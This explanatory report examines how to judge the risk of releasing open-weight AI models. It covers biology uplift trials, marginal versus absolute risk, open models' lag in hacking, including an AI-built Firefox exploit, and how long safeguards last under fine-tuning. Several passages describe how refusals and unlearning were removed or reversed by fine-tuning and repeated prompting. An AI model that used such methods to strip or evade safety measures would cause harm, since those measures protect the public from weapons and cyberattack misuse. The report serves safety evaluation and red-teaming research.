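Expert baselines also become less informative as more models reach them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records that the model, an open one built for programming, scored about as well as human experts on two tests of practical virology and work with dangerous pathogens. It scored no higher than other open models on the same tests, so matching the experts, alarming as it sounds, did not set it apart from them.

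### Why a human trial needs a control group

Uplift is about people, so measuring it requires people. Researchers often express it as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

When 30% of people complete a task with a model's help, the model has tripled the success rate if 10% would have succeeded without it, but has provided no uplift if 30% would have. To estimate how many would have succeeded without the model, researchers need a control group that does the same task without it. They should also assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise the more skilled or determined participants may end up in one group.

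An early and much-discussed study lacked such a group. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 people tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The organisers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so it would probably not cause another pandemic. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. For one to three hours, they pretended to be terrorists and questioned the ordinary version of Llama 2 side by side with a version fine-tuned to stop refusing. They could also search the web.

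The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the fine-tuned version almost always tried to help. No participant gathered all the information needed, though one came very close. All but one found the fine-tuned version much more useful, but it also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of their time.

The hackathon clearly showed how much refusals affect what a model will answer. It did not measure uplift, because no participant worked with the internet alone. Every participant used both versions of the model and the web, so it is also hard to tell how much each contributed to their progress.

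In the blog post *Public Weights?*, Jeff Kaufman asked for a follow-up with a group that had no model. He expected this group to do quite a bit worse, although a prediction market gave that only a 17% chance. He thought even this comparison would be imperfect, because outside a hackathon people can take a biology class, read textbooks or pay someone experienced to answer questions. The essay *Propaganda or Science*, which examined the biological evidence cited by Seger and colleagues, proposed testing any such claim by asking whether people could easily get the information elsewhere, and whether lack of information or something else, such as access to materials, prevents them from making a weapon.

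Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the first question. They argued that a model with no secret knowledge still makes scattered information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This is plausible, but they would have needed an internet-only group to measure how much time and effort the model saved. One of the researchers, speaking personally, later agreed that such a group would have made the study considerably more rigorous. The same researcher accepted that the study could not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that more capable open models would. That forecast may be right, but the hackathon did not test it.

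### Large gains on a screen

Zhang and colleagues compared work done with AI models to work done with only the internet. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, worked under one condition only. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

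Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p), so an accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The effect is still large, and beginners with models beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one.

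The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% on its own, while beginners using models scored 25%. The beginners had to choose between conflicting answers without the knowledge to judge them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a beginner. The gap could narrow as people learn when to trust a model.

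Models gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where people scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, part of the models' value in the other tasks came from finding public information. The virology result is less certain because the participants' instructions left something out and the models refused some requests.

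### Little clear gain in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the providers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

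The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The table converts this range into numbers of people who succeed, holding the internet-only success rate fixed.

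| Effect of the models | Success rate with models | People out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval (0.24 times) | 1.6% | About 1 |
| Observed result (0.79 times) | 5.2% | 4 |
| No effect | 6.6% | About 5 |
| Odds of success doubled | 12.3% | 9 or 10 |
| Upper end of the interval (2.62 times) | 17.2% | About 13 |
| What the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 31 |

The trial could not rule out that models more than double the number of beginners who succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial was too small because the work was much harder than the researchers expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the result is evidence against an effect that large.

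The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one in the table only by coincidence.) This suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and its estimate for tasks at which very few people succeeded relies partly on results from tasks at which many did.

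The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, one of the tasks at which many people succeeded. About 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with models finished roughly six days sooner. People with models also got further through most procedures, even when they did not finish. In DNA assembly, however, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

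Zhang and colleagues found a large effect with much the same generation of models. The people and tasks differed, so the two studies don't isolate the cause, but the contrast suggests that much of the help a model gives on a screen is lost before someone completes an experiment. Manual skill is probably only part of the explanation. Growing cells supposedly depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, yet more than half the internet-only group did it. Choosing the right DNA fragments is a largely intellectual problem, and many people failed at it even with models.

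The trial is relevant to gpt-oss because participants could use o3, OpenAI's main comparison model. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3 in biology, it probably would not have greatly improved these beginners' results either. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for help, and newer systems with specialised biological tools make fewer errors. In some ways, though, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials and let participants attempt the stages separately.

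### A smaller trial with open-weight models

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift trial in which ten people used Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing one. Most participants scored zero, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

When most people score zero, the task may be too hard to show a difference between the models. With only ten people per group, the true success rate could be as high as 26% even if all ten fail, because ten people who each have a 26% chance of success will all fail about 5% of the time. Comparing two models can show whether the new model helps more than one that people can already download, but not how much either helps beyond what people can find on the internet.

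### From uplift to harm

Suppose a trial did establish a reliable uplift. Its effect on the world would still depend on how many people try to cause harm and how likely they are to succeed:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

If 1,000 people try and each has a 0.1% chance, the formula gives one success. An uplift of 1.42 raises the expected number of successes to 1.42, which would matter a great deal if each one could start a pandemic. But if almost everyone fails because they can't get the materials, the same uplift in laboratory skill may change very little. And if models make the work look easier, as Gopal and colleagues fear, the number of attempts could rise even if the chance of success doesn't. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tried to measure any of this.

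The trials also tested beginners, who may not be the people to worry about most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology might gain more from a model, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed how much a model helped, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly all their participants had very little experience. Neither trial gave models to trained biologists.

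Assessing some other harms takes much less inference. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The model's output is itself the harm, so investigators can observe misuse directly instead of predicting it from a proxy. Hacking falls between image generation and biology. A model with the right tools can carry out an attack itself, without a beginner learning a manual skill, so a high score on a realistic hacking test is closer to evidence of real danger than a high score on a virology quiz. The hacking test still leaves out defenders, who may notice the attack and stop it.

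## Comparing a new model with those already public

After a developer fine-tunes its new model for harm and scores the result, it needs to compare the score either with the scores of models that people can already download or with a fixed level of danger. The two comparisons can lead to opposite decisions.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. In test scores, a developer can estimate it as:

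marginal difference = new model's score after fine-tuning − best public model's score after equal fine-tuning

Absolute risk is the risk a model poses by its own level of capability, whatever else is available. Here the developer compares the score with a capability threshold:

absolute difference = new model's score after fine-tuning − threshold score

A negative absolute difference means that the model is below the threshold. Neither number measures harm.

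A model can outperform every public model and still be far below the threshold. A model above the threshold can also add nothing to what is public, if someone else published an equally dangerous one a month earlier. A developer that considers only marginal risk would publish the model in this second case, while one that considers only absolute risk would withhold it, even if withholding it protected nobody.

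### The marginal-risk framework

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Researchers often showed that an open model could help with something harmful and treated that as evidence against openness. Kapoor and colleagues objected that a search engine or a closed model might have helped just as much. They also thought that people disagreed about open models partly because studies examined different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

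They proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who might misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of the harm could happen without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add after allowing for those defences.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
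6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model can write convincing fraudulent emails, but so can a competent fraudster, and spam filters and bank checks stop many frauds however well the email is written. An assessor would have to show that the model lets more frauds get past those defences, for instance by making personalised messages much cheaper.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the evidence insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Gopal and colleagues' Llama 2 hackathon, for example, would fall short at the fourth step because it had no internet-only group. This finding leaves open how large the added risk is, although people who favour openness sometimes cite the paper as evidence that it is small.

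Subtracting one model's score from another's covers only part of the fourth step. To find out what would happen without open models, Kapoor and colleagues compared them with the internet, books and closed models. Developers now mostly use a narrower baseline of earlier open models, which is easier because they can run the same tests on all of them, but it means that every release raises the baseline for the next one.

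### The comparisons for gpt-oss and Inkling

For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than it had in its earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues explain that it did so because a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after publishing weights. This reason is puzzling, because the inability to correct a mistake is usually an argument for caution, including when the mistake is in the estimate of marginal risk.

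OpenAI compared the version of gpt-oss it had fine-tuned for biology with three leading open models, all from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On long written answers about creating a biological threat, its scores were within measurement noise of all three. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in published protocols. It clearly beat the other models only on TroubleshootingBench, which is built from unpublished protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek with web browsing. The comparison didn't include the other two models because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

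Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models", though it might add a small amount of new biological capability. They also compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without browsing, with other open models, and on most of the biology tests at least one of those models already scored at or near the same level.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an outside measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks into one number, gpt-oss-120b scores below two models that were already public. Epoch AI gives it 140.8, compared with 142.2 for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 145.8 for the July 2025 version of Qwen3.

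In hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own closed model o3, so its case there was about absolute risk.

Thinking Machines relied more heavily on marginal risk when it released Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests in three areas:

- knowledge of weapons and hacking, and the ability to put that knowledge to use;
- a broad range of other misuse, including misuse of tools;
- harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with harmless requests that looked similar.

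In each area, the company found both models in line with other open-weight models. It added that defenders were already dealing with models at least as strong.

The company also wrote that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It therefore considered whether image and audio input, ease of customisation or greater accessibility would make Inkling easier to misuse than an equally capable rival. This is sensible because two models can get the same score on a biology test while one needs a rack of expensive chips and the other runs on a single machine, and more people could misuse the second. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk could also depend on how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and on how often it gives false answers, but they compared only scores. This omission may have mattered because gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip.

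### When only the new model gets fine-tuned

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but did not give rival models the same training, and acknowledges that it therefore underestimated them. The comparison overstates the marginal difference by however much a rival would have gained from that training.

Fine-tuning only the new model can exaggerate how much its release would add. In a hypothetical example, a new model scores 50 as trained and 58 after malicious fine-tuning. The best public model scores 52 as downloaded and would score 59 after the same fine-tuning. A developer that fine-tunes only its own model would find that the release adds 6 points. Comparing both models after fine-tuning gives a difference of −1, so the release would add nothing.

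OpenAI reduced the bias partly by using tricks and repeated attempts to get answers from rival models that refused the questions about biological threats. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to be DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, to estimate how much browsing would help an open model. It did not retrain any of the rival models, and says it lacked the capacity to retrain them all.

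This bias makes a release look riskier than it is, so it strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk. A developer that finds a large difference in this kind of test should fine-tune the strongest rival before concluding that its own model is unusually dangerous. It could at least remove the rival's refusals or use an "uncensored" copy that others have already published.

The same bias can distort estimates of how dangerous the public models already are. If testers fine-tune only the newest model for harm, the older models' scores will understate what a determined group could do with them. A government that relied on these scores would think it had more time to prepare than it does.

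Comparing the ordinary versions of all the models doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did on the questions about biological threats, would look harmless next to one that answers.

Thinking Machines does not say whether it also removed refusals from the models it compared with Inkling. If it did not, doing so would probably have made the comparison more favourable to Inkling.

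Noise also makes models hard to compare. Some of OpenAI's results have confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so the company often could not tell whether two models were equally capable.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the best public model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability, and experts have agreed on a threshold of 60. Five developers then release models one after another, each scoring 4 points higher than the best model already public. These numbers are invented.

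| Release | Best public score before | New model's score | Marginal difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | +4 | −16 |
| 2 | 44 | 48 | +4 | −12 |
| 3 | 48 | 52 | +4 | −8 |
| 4 | 52 | 56 | +4 | −4 |
| 5 | 56 | 60 | +4 | 0 |

If five developers release models in turn, each scoring 4 points above the best public model before it, each can truthfully report that its release adds only 4 points. If the test has a wide confidence interval, each may even report no significant difference from existing models. Together, the five releases have raised the best public score by 20 points and reached the threshold, and nobody can withdraw any of them.

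Requiring smaller steps would only delay this. With d as the size of each step, the number of releases it takes to reach the threshold is:

number of releases = (threshold score − starting score) ÷ d

A limit of 2 points per release would double the number of releases from five to ten. A developer that tracks only the marginal column sees the same number every time and misses the absolute score approaching the threshold. It may also need to stop releasing models before the score reaches the threshold. If its malicious fine-tuning produces a score 5 points lower than a later, better-equipped group could achieve, the fourth model could eventually reach 61.

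Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge this problem in their own argument. They caution that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because the most capable open models could reach High or Critical levels through a series of releases, none of which stands out on its own. They add that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High.

Real releases already follow something like this pattern in general ability. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 142.2 in May 2025, Qwen3 145.8 in July, DeepSeek-V3.2 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 151.6 in April. Each step was less than 4 points, but the total rise was more than 9 points in under a year, which is larger than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 spans almost 11 points, so a statistical comparison of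 any two neighbouring models would probably have shown no clear difference. The index doesn't measure danger, and nobody has shown that the same steps occurred in biology or hacking.

A fixed baseline would also show how the increases add up. Developers could compare every new model with the best public model on a particular date or, as in the question Kapoor and colleagues posed, with a world without open models. The fifth developer in the invented example would then have to report an increase of 20 points instead of 4.

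### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. Its May 2026 estimate, which covers the period since January, was four months and 8 points. The two estimates are too close to establish that the gap is widening.

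In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the lag in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second is a group of simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

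On the separate tasks, the open-weight GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and a model may get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking skill. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM 5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

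AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but it answered after a few repeated attempts.

A model's price matters as well as its capability, because an attacker with a cheaper model can afford more attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek was the weakest of the three in this test, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

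In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2, scored on hacking where closed models had six to seven months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that open models had fallen further behind since July, because Epoch's hacking index uses different tests from AISI's. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Closed models had also improved sharply in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match those gains.

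GLM 5.3 has nearly matched Mythos Preview on at least one benchmark. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. GLM 5.3 produced a complete working attack on a component of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM 5.3 came out in August, so it lagged Mythos Preview by about four months on this benchmark.

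Anthropic's tests also show why a small marginal difference can be misleading when earlier models score near zero. On a set of 100 harder tasks, GLM 5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. The score rose by only four points, but attackers using an open model could now succeed at some of these tasks.

These lags cover general ability and hacking, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. Biology is a concern because OpenAI was already treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that domain by July 2025. If the general lag of three to four months applied there too, open models would have reached a similar level before the end of 2025. It may not apply, since biological skill depends partly on specialised documents that a developer can leave out of the training data. In mid-2025, OpenAI could reasonably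 assume that the public frontier was below the threshold. A developer releasing an open model now should not assume this and should measure the model's biological ability directly.

### GLM 5.3 and the Firefox fixes

Benchmarks do not show whether a model can attack software that people actually use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack browsers that still have it.

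GLM 5.3 produced attacks on six Firefox releases without human help, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer and steal saved passwords. According to a Russian-language account, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. Each also relied on a previously unpublished flaw that let it escape the browser's protective isolation. Epoch told Mozilla, which closed that flaw in its 27 October release.

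The same approach failed against Chrome, despite about $100,000 in spending. GLM 5.3's success with Firefox therefore doesn't mean that it can break any browser, though a stronger model might succeed against Chrome.

The experiment is good evidence about absolute capability, because the target was real software and the result was a working attack. Estimating the marginal risk takes more work, and the framework of Kapoor and colleagues helps identify what is missing. The threat is clear, but some of the risk already existed, because attackers exploited patch gaps before AI models could help. The evidence of added risk is that the attack was cheap and fast to produce and didn't need a skilled person. A full estimate would also need the cost of doing the same thing with human experts or an older open model. Defenders can respond by shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering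 it, and Mozilla can do much of this itself.

### Whether withholding one model helps

Supporters of a release often argue that withholding the model would change little because people can already download one that is equally good. Thinking Machines made this argument for Inkling. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies a similar argument to Anthropic's closed Mythos models. He reads a joint warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

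If a public model is already as useful to attackers as Inkling, the argument for releasing Inkling is strong. An attacker who can't get Inkling will use the other model and lose almost nothing, while honest users will lose whatever Inkling does better. But the developer has to show that the other model is as useful to attackers after the same fine-tuning, and that it is just as cheap and easy to run.

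The reply is much weaker for a model that would become the best one available. Withholding it delays attackers until someone publishes another as good, perhaps a few months later. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A few months is long enough for several Firefox releases, but it would do much less for a hospital that runs old equipment it cannot update, or for a country without enough vaccine factories.

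In the five-release example, every developer could also have defended its release by pointing to the model before it. Each would have been right that holding back could achieve little if the others continued. If all five had agreed to stop at 50, the third model would have stayed private and the public frontier would have remained at 48.

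## Measuring whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

A developer can try to make a model safer to publish instead of withholding it. One way is to train the model to refuse to share dangerous knowledge, which leaves that knowledge in the weights. Another is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Neither model gives a useful answer to dangerous questions, so someone who only types in questions may not notice the difference, but someone who fine-tunes both models will.

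*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as often just a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model, which a little further training removes. If a model never learned a subject, though, someone has to find good material and pay to train it from the beginning. This supports Seger and colleagues' advice to leave worrying abilities out of open models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

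### Durability as a cost

Fine-tuning also lets testers measure how deep a safeguard goes. They train the protected model on the subject it is supposed not to know, test it at intervals, and compare its score with that of the same model without the safeguard:

durability = the least further training after which the protected model matches the unprotected one

Enough training can undo any safeguard, so a curve is a more useful test result than a pass or fail. The curve shows how much ability an attacker regains for a given number of training steps, amount of computing power or sum of money.

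Makers of safes already rate their products by how long they withstand a specified attacker with specified tools, without claiming that nobody can open them. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*).

Testing a model only before and after fine-tuning doesn't show how long its safeguards lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up with the same score. Their software tests a model every 100 steps. Each time, it multiplies the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong by the model's average score on general tests, then adds up the results over the whole run. The multiplication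 keeps a broken model from looking safe. One version of Llama 3 with a built-in safeguard got most of the biology questions wrong but came last of 11 models because its general ability had collapsed.

A single score makes it easy to rank models but is less useful for deciding whether to release one. A model that knew little biology to begin with also scores well, and the top-ranked model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, had none of the special defences being compared. The score also doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to spend.

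### Safeguards added after training

Unlearning techniques are meant to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their effects.

Some safeguards' developers had reported much greater durability, and a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which retested two of these safeguards, helps explain why. TAR's developers had claimed that it kept hazardous biology knowledge out of a Llama 3 model through as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They measured this with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%, and reported that two particular attacks failed completely and a third raised the score only to about 45%.

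Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, changing only the randomness in training. The best run of each attack scored more than 60%, close to the unprotected model. The inventors' results fell within the range of the repeated runs, so they were genuine but unrepresentative. An attacker can repeat the training and keep the most capable copy, so the best run is more informative than a single run or an average.

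An early version of the TAR model also scored near chance on questions in the standard format, but above 45% when researchers changed the format slightly. Its developers found an error in their training data and released a corrected version without this weakness. But this version often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and it scored about 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the original Llama model. Its low score on hazardous biology may therefore partly reflect general damage to the model.

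Both methods date from 2024, and later ones may do better. But the same mistakes could affect any durability test, including tests of filtered models.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports the most thorough public test so far of filtering language models' training data. Researchers from EleutherAI, an open AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design and amount of training but saw differently filtered text, so the researchers could attribute differences in biology knowledge to the filter.

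The filter first checked each document against a list of specialist terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strictest version discarded the rest, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small language model in the final phase to identify and keep harmless documents that the list had caught, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

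The researchers tested for biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

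They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid the added safeguards, but the filtered models' biology scores stayed low.

Filtering did not appear to reduce ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, the models were weak for their size because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biology test. The filters also removed a lot of harmless science, and a stronger model might lose something that these tests would not detect. Qi and colleagues' work also suggests caution because O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average of four attacks, while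 an attacker would use whichever worked best.

### When the prompt supplies the missing information

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question.

Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, did better here. It disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, so the model struggled even when given the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected the model against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

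O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that only looks things up may offer an attacker limited uplift, because the attacker could search for the same documents without it. This argument is less reassuring for a more capable model, which could explain and combine the documents. The concern applies particularly to a model like gpt-oss, which could browse the web when OpenAI released it.

### What the resistance costs to overcome

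Ten thousand steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more for very little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a full run against one of the Deep Ignorance models would cost about $50 in computing. This figure is only a rough guide to the true cost, because they treat a run of this length as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models resist throughout it.

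Computing is only part of what an attacker needs:

cost of restoring an ability = computing + suitable training data + expertise

O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main obstacle for attackers. The harmless datasets and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, thousands of times the computing cost of one attack. Dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attack would take.

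Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is easier to get. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The models had up to 3 billion parameters. The filter made them worse at several tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, but in the largest model, retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, and predictions about some other virus families barely changed.

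Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, from less than a dollar for the smallest model to between $47 and $79 for the largest. By a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, even $79 corresponds to less than half a percent of the computing power used to train the largest model. Filtering is therefore a much weaker barrier for biological models whose missing data is public than for language models whose missing data an attacker would have to write or collect.

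Data filtering may be more effective in larger models but still not durable enough. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the models' knowledge of neighbouring areas of biology. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the token-filtered model in medicine. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed.

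The factor of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from filtered data. An attacker would train on medical text instead, so restoring the knowledge wouldn't necessarily take 7,000 times as much compute. When Rathi and Radford tested this kind of attack, filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, so a developer may be able to combine filtering with refusal training. Filtering could in theory make refusals worse, since a model may need to recognise a subject to decline to discuss it.

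### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict Deep Ignorance. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several broader biology-related datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

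| | Deep Ignorance | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter removed | Every document with two or more listed terms, in the strictest version | Hazardous documents, plus about half of several biology datasets |
| Comparison | The same kind of model trained on unfiltered data | A different model, o4-mini |
| Main ability tested | Recall of specialist facts | A wider range of biology skills |
| Effect on biology scores | Large | None visible |

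The most likely explanation is that halving a dataset leaves most of its knowledge available. If 100 documents describe a technique, a model trained on 50 of them can still learn it. A strict filter is meant to remove all 100. Larger models may also learn more from each document, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether they need more extensive filtering. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, because they removed far more than half of the relevant text.

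Part of the difference may also come from the tests themselves. Finding an error in a laboratory procedure takes general scientific reasoning, which a model can learn from thousands of harmless sources, while answering a quiz on specialist facts depends more on having been trained on particular documents.

The comparison is weaker than the one in Deep Ignorance. OpenAI did not train a second gpt-oss on the full data, so some other difference between the two models could have hidden an effect. The comparison also didn't show what the hazardous-document filter achieved, because it concerned the halved datasets. Casper and colleagues complain that developers rarely publish how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

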